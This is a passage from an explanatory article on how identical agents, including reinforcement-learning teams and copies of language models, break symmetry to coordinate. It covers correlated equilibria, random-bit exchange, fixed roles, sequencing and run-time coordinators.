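Each figure comes from only four or five training runs, but the effect is far larger than the variation between runs. Two-player agents trained with the strong bonus also beat the previous best score with unfamiliar partners, 24.30, which came from a method designed for playing with such partners. The strong bonus required changing only one setting of a standard algorithm.

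The unfamiliar partners in these tests come from the same algorithm with a different random start, so they are less unfamiliar than they sound. Two-player teams trained with different bonuses were also nearly perfectly compatible, but only when both bonuses were high and close to each other.

Compatible policies can still perform poorly. In another example from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team earns 10 if Bob guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns 1 if he declines to guess. Alice can switch a light on or off with no penalty, show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a payoff of 1.

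A team trained on its own learns a code, such as "on" for cat, and earns 10. Another team may learn the reverse code, and a pair with one member from each team then earns −10. The best plan without an arbitrary code is to show the pet, which earns 7. In the experiments, teams found this plan once the bonus had a weight of about 8.

If showing the pet reduces the payoff by 8 instead of 3, the best plan without a code is still to show it, for a payoff of 2. But Alice learns to end the game and earn 1, because Bob is so unpredictable during training. At a weight of 8, Bob guesses right only 71% of the time even after seeing the pet, guesses wrong 6% of the time and otherwise declines. This earns about 6.8 on average before the deduction for showing the pet, which leaves 3.8 if the deduction is 3 and −1.2 if it is 8.

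At the higher cost, showing the pet becomes worthwhile during training only if the weight is below about 4. But the players already adopt a code at any weight below about 8, whatever it costs to show the pet, so no setting of the bonus leads to the best compatible plan. Removing the randomness afterwards doesn't help either, because by then Alice's most probable action is to end the game.

The same problem appeared in Yokai, a cooperative memory game. Agents scored as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own only when the bonus was so strong that they hardly learned to play. In Overcooked, by contrast, scores with unfamiliar partners could still improve at a bonus weight of 0.5, at least five times the weight used in earlier studies.

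The type of bonus matters too. Some algorithms reward agents for reaching situations where they can act unpredictably. In the game with actions a, b and c, suppose that a payoff of 2 leads to another round in which the players choose among ten actions that do nothing. This kind of bonus encourages both players to match on a or on b to reach the extra round. A stronger bonus increases the incentive to adopt an arbitrary convention.

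### Copies of a language model

Language-model agents often work in teams of copies too, but usually without training for the specific task. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such copies can divide work without communicating. In its main task, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both agents name a target at the same time.

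In Competitive episodes, the team collects a target only if exactly one agent names it. In Cooperative episodes, both agents must name the same target. Mixed episodes contain targets of both kinds. An episode succeeds only if the team collects every target in time.

The agents were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, with identical prompts except for one line that called one agent Leader and the other Follower. The researchers ran 150 episodes of each type with seven prompting methods, and got the following success rates.

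| Prompting method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: reason about the scene, then act | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Focal: choose the option that stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| CFD: reject conventions that could equally be reversed | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Theory of mind: predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| ProAgent: infer the partner's intention | 69% | 72% | 35% |
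| HypMinds: test hypotheses about the partner's strategy | 66% | 62% | 47% |
| Theory of Scene: derive a division of labour from the scene and the roles | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The low Competitive scores are not evidence of a randomised equilibrium. Yuan and colleagues calculate that agents with a shared strategy can finish without a collision at most 27% of the time, but the ten-step limit leaves room for six collisions. Two simple programs that each picked at random among the remaining targets would collide fewer than two times on average and succeed in 98% of episodes. All six of the other prompting methods did worse.

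The failure is closer to one of identical deterministic choices. Both copies read the same scene, choose the same salient target and collide. They then revise their choices in the same way and collide again. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does little to change this. In one test, agents given the Theory of Scene prompt but no labels to tell them apart completed 0.7% of Competitive episodes at temperature 0 and 11% at temperature 1. Picking words more randomly evidently doesn't make the agents choose evenly among the targets.

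When the second agent received the list of targets in reverse order, ReAct's success rate rose from 41% to 95% in Competitive episodes and fell from 97% to 0% in Cooperative ones. Each agent tends to pick the first target on its own list, so the two tend to choose the same target when their lists match and different targets when one list is reversed. The Cooperative failure is therefore a mismatch of conventions, since each agent follows a consistent rule.

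Labels are useful only if the agents have a rule for using them. At temperature 0, ReAct agents called Leader and Follower completed no Competitive episodes in the table-top version of the task, the same as agents without labels. With the Theory of Scene prompt at the same temperature, agents with these labels succeeded in 100% of episodes, and agents with the plain names A0 and A1 succeeded in 93%.

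However, the successful prompt also contains instructions to decide whether each target needs one agent or several, put the targets in a standard order, and divide them by role. The experiment therefore shows that copies can apply a convention when a designer gives them its outline, but it is weaker evidence that they can find one unaided. Yuan and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study, by Adrian Hayler and others, did not settle on a convention even though they were told that their partner was an identical copy.

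Predicting a copy of oneself can be hard. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both choose the blue one and collide. After the first step of a Competitive episode, agents with the theory-of-mind prompt predicted their partner's choice correctly about 30% of the time, even though they could see its past actions. In Cooperative episodes they were right about 92% of the time, but agents that made no predictions performed better in those episodes.

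Prediction can work better with a partner that reasons differently. A pair with one ReAct agent and one theory-of-mind agent completed 97% of Competitive episodes in one assignment of roles and 74% in the other, compared with 73% for two theory-of-mind agents and 41% for two ReAct agents.

How badly copies collide also depends on the model. With ReAct, copies of GPT-OSS-20B completed 93% of Competitive episodes, while copies of Gemma-4-26B and two versions of Qwen3.5 completed 41% to 49%. With Theory of Scene, all four models tested averaged at least 98%. These are fairly small open models, and larger systems may behave differently.

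The researchers also ran two established benchmarks. In Overcooked, where two agents share a kitchen and a goal, ReAct teams served an average of 2.4 dishes per episode and Theory of Scene teams served 3.7. In GovSim, five agents harvest for themselves from a pool that regrows, but taking too much destroys it. The pool lasted for 27% of the rounds with ReAct agents and 85% with Theory of Scene agents. GovSim isn't a common-payoff game, though, so conflicting interests may explain part of the overharvesting.

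With 100 agents, GovSim also requires copies to act differently from one another. The pool can then sustain a harvest of only half a unit per agent, but agents must take whole units, so half of them have to take one unit while the rest take nothing.

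## Design measures that restore the efficient outcome

A team of copies loses payoff when nothing distinguishes its members when they act. A designer can prevent this by giving them a distinguishing feature, letting them create one, or choosing a plan that doesn't need one.

### Public signals and private recommendations

Suppose both players see the same coin flip before each round of XOR. Copies of one policy respond to it in the same way, so their average payoff is still at most one half after either result. In any game, copies that have all seen the same signal still play a symmetric profile, so a public signal can't raise their average payoff above the symmetric optimum.

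A public signal does help copies that have to match. In the colour game described earlier, players who can't single out one of the three better colours settle for red and earn 10. If a screen displays "blue", they can all choose blue and earn 12.

Shared randomness can also lower the payoff. If two players in the XOR game generate their coin tosses from the same random seed, the tosses always match, and the average payoff falls from one half to 0.

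In XOR, a useful signal has to tell the two players different things, as a traffic light does when it shows red to one road and green to the other. Robert Aumann described such devices in 1974. The device draws a joint action $a$ with probability $q(a)$ and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution $q$ is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a recommendation. In a common-payoff game, this means that for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

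$$\sum_{a_{-i}} q(a_i,a_{-i})\,[u(a_i,a_{-i}) - u(a_i',a_{-i})] \ge 0.$$

For XOR, the device can toss a coin and recommend either "first" to player 1 and "second" to player 2, or the reverse. A player who hears "first" knows that the other has heard "second", so following the recommendation earns 1 and ignoring it earns 0.

When players share a payoff, any device that recommends only optimal plans produces a correlated equilibrium, because no departure can beat the maximum. Correlated equilibria can still have poor outcomes, since they include every Nash equilibrium, even the one in which each player flips a fair coin. The device must also send each player their own recommendation, because if both receive the one meant for player 1, they clash every time.

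### Learning to use a signal

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player would do better by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, give a rule by which agents reach one with the highest total payoff. They motivate it with a two-player game in which the players have separate payoffs. At its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random among three actions and earn about 1/3 each. A device that draws from the six outcomes with non-zero payoffs gives each player about 1/2.

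Under their rule, all agents see the same random number between 0 and 1 in every round. Each agent's strategy divides this range into equal parts and assigns an action to each part. An agent sees only this number and its own payoffs, and it is in one of two states, "content" or "discontent". Learning proceeds in periods with three phases:

- All agents follow their current strategies and record their average payoffs.
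- A discontent agent tries a random strategy. A content agent nearly always keeps its strategy, but occasionally tries a single fixed action.
- A content agent that experimented keeps the new strategy only if its payoff rose by more than a set margin. A content agent that didn't experiment becomes discontent if its payoff has fallen. A discontent agent keeps the strategy it tried and is more likely to become content if its payoff is high.

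Borowski and colleagues prove that if agents experiment rarely enough, they play an efficient coarse correlated equilibrium with probability close to 1 at any sufficiently late time. The proof assumes that the agents' strategies can express such an equilibrium and that no group of agents is isolated from the effects of the others' actions. In a simulated two-player game, the agents spent 9% of the later rounds in the efficient equilibrium when the exploration rate was 0.15, and 87% when it was 0.01.

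The rule converges very slowly. In the version the proof covers, each phase lasts more than $10^{10}$ rounds for two agents at an exploration rate of 0.01, and more than $10^{20}$ rounds for three. The simulations used shorter phases and a coarser comparison of payoffs. Borowski and colleagues didn't try smaller exploration rates because they slow convergence so much.

Under this rule, identical agents come to act differently because each runs its own experiments and remembers its own results. A team with a common payoff doesn't need the shared random number, because its best plan is a fixed joint action. The shared number is useful when players want different outcomes, or when a rival team could exploit a predictable plan. The learning rule in Marden's (2017) *Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning* doesn't use one. Its agents match an efficient coarse correlated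 equilibrium in their long-run frequencies, but Borowski and colleagues note that they do so by following a predictable cycle.

Other methods train the agents separately and need the signal only afterwards. In *V-Learning* (2021), agents learn multi-step games without communicating, then correlate their policies with a single broadcast of a random seed. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) also uses a common seed. One seed is enough there because the agents have different policies to apply it to.

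Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, start with identical agents who compete for radio channels. A transmission fails if two agents use the same channel. Each agent first picks a channel at random. After a collision it falls silent with probability $p$, and a silent agent moves to a channel if it finds one free. With $N$ agents and one channel, the expected time until exactly one agent transmits grows no faster than

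$$\frac{\log N}{p(1-p)}.$$

Cigler and Faltings add a public signal, such as a clock, and let the agents learn a separate allocation for each of its values. This makes the outcome fairer, because different agents win the channel at different times. The agents' private random choices break the tie, not the signal, so a team that cares only about its total payoff can leave the signal out and learn a single allocation, which is faster. The method needs repeated rounds and feedback about collisions, as role-taking among people does. Cigler and Faltings report that another group built it into a real wireless network and got two to three times the throughput of random access.

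### Exchanging random bits

Agents can also use randomness to distinguish themselves before they act. According to *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021), Angluin showed in 1980 that a randomised procedure can elect a leader in a network of anonymous computers, usually a ring, but no deterministic procedure can. In the simplest version for a team, each agent draws $k$ random bits, sends them to the others and counts how many agents drew a higher number. That count is its rank, and all agents use the same rule to turn ranks into actions.

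Two agents draw the same number with probability $2^{-k}$. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the probability of at least one tie is approximately

$$1 - e^{-n(n-1)/2^{k+1}},$$

and never more than $n(n-1)/2^{k+1}$. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$k \ge \log_2\frac{n(n-1)}{2\delta}.$$

Keeping the risk of a tie to one in a million requires 20 random bits per agent for a team of two, 26 for a team of ten and 39 for a team of a thousand. Doubling a large team adds about two bits per agent. If tied agents can draw again, a tie delays the team but does not reduce its payoff.

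When the players are fully interchangeable, they need only their ranks to carry out an optimal plan. Patil and colleagues used the same idea when they built a random ranking into a neural network, but their agents have to learn what to do with their ranks.

The bits must be independent. Copies that start from the same saved state, including the state of their random number generators, draw the same numbers forever, so more bits don't help. The messages must also arrive. Suppose three agents draw 90, 50 and 20, and the second never receives the 90. It then ranks itself first and takes the same action as the agent that drew 90.

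### Fixed roles

A designer who knows the team in advance can assign roles before deployment. In the robot-butler example from Emmons and colleagues, where each group of guests can reach three of the four butlers, a shared program that holds drink with probability $p$ earns an average per group of

$$2 - 2(1-p)^3 - p^3.$$

Even at the best value of $p$, which gives a payoff of about 1.66, a group finds no drink 7% of the time and only drink 20% of the time. Giving one diagonal pair a program for food and the other a program for drink avoids both failures and achieves the full payoff of 2.

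Two programs are enough for four robots, so the installer has to give each robot only one bit of information, but that bit has to depend on where the robot stands. If each robot chose between the two programs by tossing a coin, the average would be 1.625, slightly worse than the best shared program.

Fixed roles need no communication while the robots work, but they depend on correct installation. If a robot that should hold drink gets the food program, one group has no drink and the average falls to 1.5. The opposite mistake lowers it to 1.75. If a drink butler breaks down, the average also falls to 1.5, and a spare robot can replace it only if somebody tells the spare which role to take.

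### Acting in sequence

If Auto moves first and Mobile can see where it went, Mobile can serve the other group. Both taxis can run the same program: drive to work if nobody has chosen yet, and otherwise take the trip that is left. Similarly, $n$ identical agents can cover $n$ jobs if each in turn takes the first untaken job on a common list. This recovers the full payoff without central control, but it takes $n$ turns, and each agent has to see the earlier choices correctly.

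One objection is that agreeing on an order already breaks the symmetry between the taxis. If each waits for the other, neither moves, and if both try to move first, they may clash.

Identical agents can settle who goes first by each waiting a random length of time. If each of two agents picks one of $m$ time slots at random, they start together with probability $1/m$. Using 1,024 slots gives the same chance of a tie as exchanging ten random bits, but the first agent to start waits about a third of the slots on average. Random delays are slower than messages, but they work when agents can watch each other and cannot communicate.

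Acting in sequence solves the coordination problem when an order already exists. Circumstances often provide one, as when one robot reaches a door before another, and the designer then needs a rule only for near-simultaneous arrivals. If there is no existing order, the problem becomes how to create one.

### A coordinator at run time

Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that cooperative teams should often keep a central coordinator after training. Most current methods use central information only in training. In their proposal, a coordinator observes the whole team's state and sends each agent a high-level signal, such as a role or a sub-goal, every $k$ steps. Between signals, each agent acts on its own observations and the latest signal it received. The proposal is for fleets, such as warehouse robots, with a single operator that already collects this information. Large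 robot fleets already work similarly, with a central planner that assigns tasks and routes while each robot handles its local movements.

They illustrate the benefit with a collision game. Each of $N$ identical agents has to choose one of $N$ lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and an agent that shares a lane subtracts $c$. Lee and colleagues prove that the only symmetric Nash equilibrium is uniform random choice. Since the best shared strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, it must be this one. The expected reward per agent is

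$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^{N-1} - c\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^{N-1}\right],$$

which approaches $1/e - c(1-1/e)$ as $N$ grows. This limit is negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.58. A coordinator that assigns each agent its own lane earns 1 per agent, so the gain per agent approaches $(1+c)(1-1/e)$. In large teams, collisions therefore don't average out.

The negative rewards depend on a rule that forces every agent to enter a lane. Suppose an agent can also stay out and add nothing. If each agent enters with probability $r$ and picks a lane at random, the reward per agent in a large team is

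$$r\,[(1+c)e^{-r} - c].$$

This is positive for small enough $r$, whatever the value of $c$. The table compares the best choice of $r$ with compulsory entry.

| Collision cost $c$ | Reward per agent if all must enter | Best reward if agents may stay out | Share of agents that enter | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 47% | 1 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.14 | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.09 | 19% | 1 |

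Lee and colleagues describe the gap at $c \ge 1$ as the difference between a functioning and a non-functioning system. If agents can stay out, the uncoordinated system functions, but poorly. At $c = 1$, this option reduces the coordinator's advantage from 1.26 to 0.86 per agent, which is still most of the available payoff.

A simpler fix would be to give each agent an identity number and a fixed lane. Lee and colleagues accept that this solves the static game, but they argue that fixed roles become outdated when the best assignment changes with something no agent can see. In their second example, four agents work for 200 steps and the correct assignment changes every 25. A coordinator that sends new roles every $k$ steps catches every change if $k \le 25$. If changes come at times unrelated to the updates, agents spend an average of about $k/2$ steps in the wrong roles after each change,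 or about 10% of the time for $k = 5$.

This is a good argument for using a coordinator when agents get no usable feedback. Cigler and Faltings's agents can detect collisions, so they can search for a new allocation on their own. A designer would have to compare how long that search takes with how often conditions change.

Lee and colleagues also consider having agents learn to send messages to one another instead, but argue that learned messages make it harder to tell which agent caused a failure, often work only among the agents that learned them, and scale poorly. The first two points don't apply to a fixed protocol such as exchanging random bits. But random bits only help agents act differently from one another, while a coordinator can also tell them which assignment currently works.

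A coordinator adds overhead and delay and can itself fail. These designs generally assume that the coordinator can be trusted, and they offer no guarantee against corrupted signals. Incomplete monitoring and very large teams also remain open problems. If the coordinator disappears, agents can continue with their last signal or switch to a policy that needs no signal. In one configuration of the second example, losing the coordinator reduced the team's total reward from 670 to 432.

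Losing one message can be worse than losing all of them. Suppose the coordinator tells two XOR players to swap roles and only one receives the message. They then take the same action and score 0 until the next update. If neither had received it, they would have kept scoring 1. Agents should therefore switch only after they have all confirmed the new roles, as long as the old roles still work. If the old roles have stopped working, waiting for confirmation also loses payoff.

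### A smaller payoff for certain

If agents can neither communicate nor tell themselves apart, the designer may be able to give them an action that works when everyone takes it. In the ten-robot game, this is the sure action, which has a slightly lower payoff than the coordinated split. For two robots that meet on a narrow bridge, it might be a detour that both can use at once.

Suppose XOR had a third action that paid $s$ if both players chose it and nothing if only one did. If $s$ exceeded one half, both choosing this action would pay more than tossing coins does on average. The players would need no messages, roles or random numbers, but they would earn $1-s$ less than the full payoff in every round, including rounds in which coin tosses would have earned it.

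Such a plan is safest when the payoff falls if one agent deviates alone, because that agent then has a reason to return. Emmons and colleagues' three-action example with ties doesn't meet this condition, since the team earns 1 as long as either agent takes the safe action. An agent that deviates alone loses nothing, so learning doesn't correct it. If both agents later drift to the same unsafe action, the team earns −10.

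### Average payoff and reliability

A sure payoff $s$ can be worth choosing even when it is one half or less, because an average doesn't show how often the team fails completely. Two XOR players who toss coins average one half, but they get the full payoff in half the rounds on average and nothing in the rest. That would mean half of all parcels don't arrive if the payoff is a delivery, or half of all passages through a junction end in a crash if the payoff is safe passage.

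The next table compares several arrangements in XOR over ten rounds. The certain plan uses the third action with $s = 1/2$.

| Arrangement | Average payoff per round | Chance that no round pays zero |
|---|---|---|
| Each player tosses a new coin every round | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Each player tosses one coin at the start and repeats that action | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both always take the certain action | 0.50 | 100% |
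| The players exchange ten random bits every round and toss private coins after a tie | 0.9995 | 99.5% |
| The players have correctly assigned fixed roles | 1 | 100% |

The first three arrangements have the same average, but they need different tests. If the players flip new coins every round, a short trial will almost certainly reveal the failures. If each player repeats one action, a given pair either always succeeds or always fails, so a developer who tests a single pair has an even chance of seeing no problem. A useful test therefore has to include many pairs.

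A designer can require the payoff to reach a level $r$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In one round of XOR with $r = 1$, identical agents without signals can't meet this requirement for any $\delta$ below one half, however well they train. If they exchange $k$ random bits and toss private coins after a tie, they fail with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, so nine bits are enough to keep the risk below one in a thousand. That probability includes only failures from ties. Lost messages and faulty random number generators add to the risk and may account for most of it in practice.

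### Agents whose designers never agreed

Most of these measures assume that one designer controls the whole team. Taxis from two firms may share the goal of serving both groups of passengers but lack a common rule for splitting up. Suppose one firm's taxis drive to work if they have the higher serial number in a pair, and the other firm's drive to work if they have the lower. Whenever taxis from the two firms meet, they make the same trip, so they do worse than if they had tossed coins. Neither firm would discover this by testing its own taxis, because each rule works perfectly within its own fleet.

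Exchanging random numbers doesn't remove the problem, because the taxis still need to agree on which trip goes with the higher number. Fixed roles and orders of play require a similar agreement. Lee and colleagues' coordinator doesn't provide it either, because they explicitly exclude settings such as autonomous driving, where each vehicle plans for itself. Training methods that make partners compatible can remove some arbitrary conventions, but every efficient plan in XOR includes an arbitrary convention.

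The firms could agree on a convention before deployment. For two taxis, they would have to settle one binary choice and how the taxis exchange and compare serial numbers. A regulator or an industry body could also set the convention, as traffic law does for priority at a junction. The firms could also exchange copies of their software and test mixed pairs, which would immediately expose the clash between their serial-number rules.

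Without any agreement, an agent can still be programmed to adapt if it meets the same partner repeatedly and can see whether each round succeeded. In repeated XOR, it can choose its action by coin toss until the two actions differ, then keep repeating the action that succeeded. This rule works with any partner that also repeats its action after a success. On average, one round fails before the first success, even if the partner follows a fixed rule until then instead of tossing coins. Where even one failure is unacceptable, agents that can't rely on a common convention need an action that is safe whatever the other does, such as stopping before the junction.
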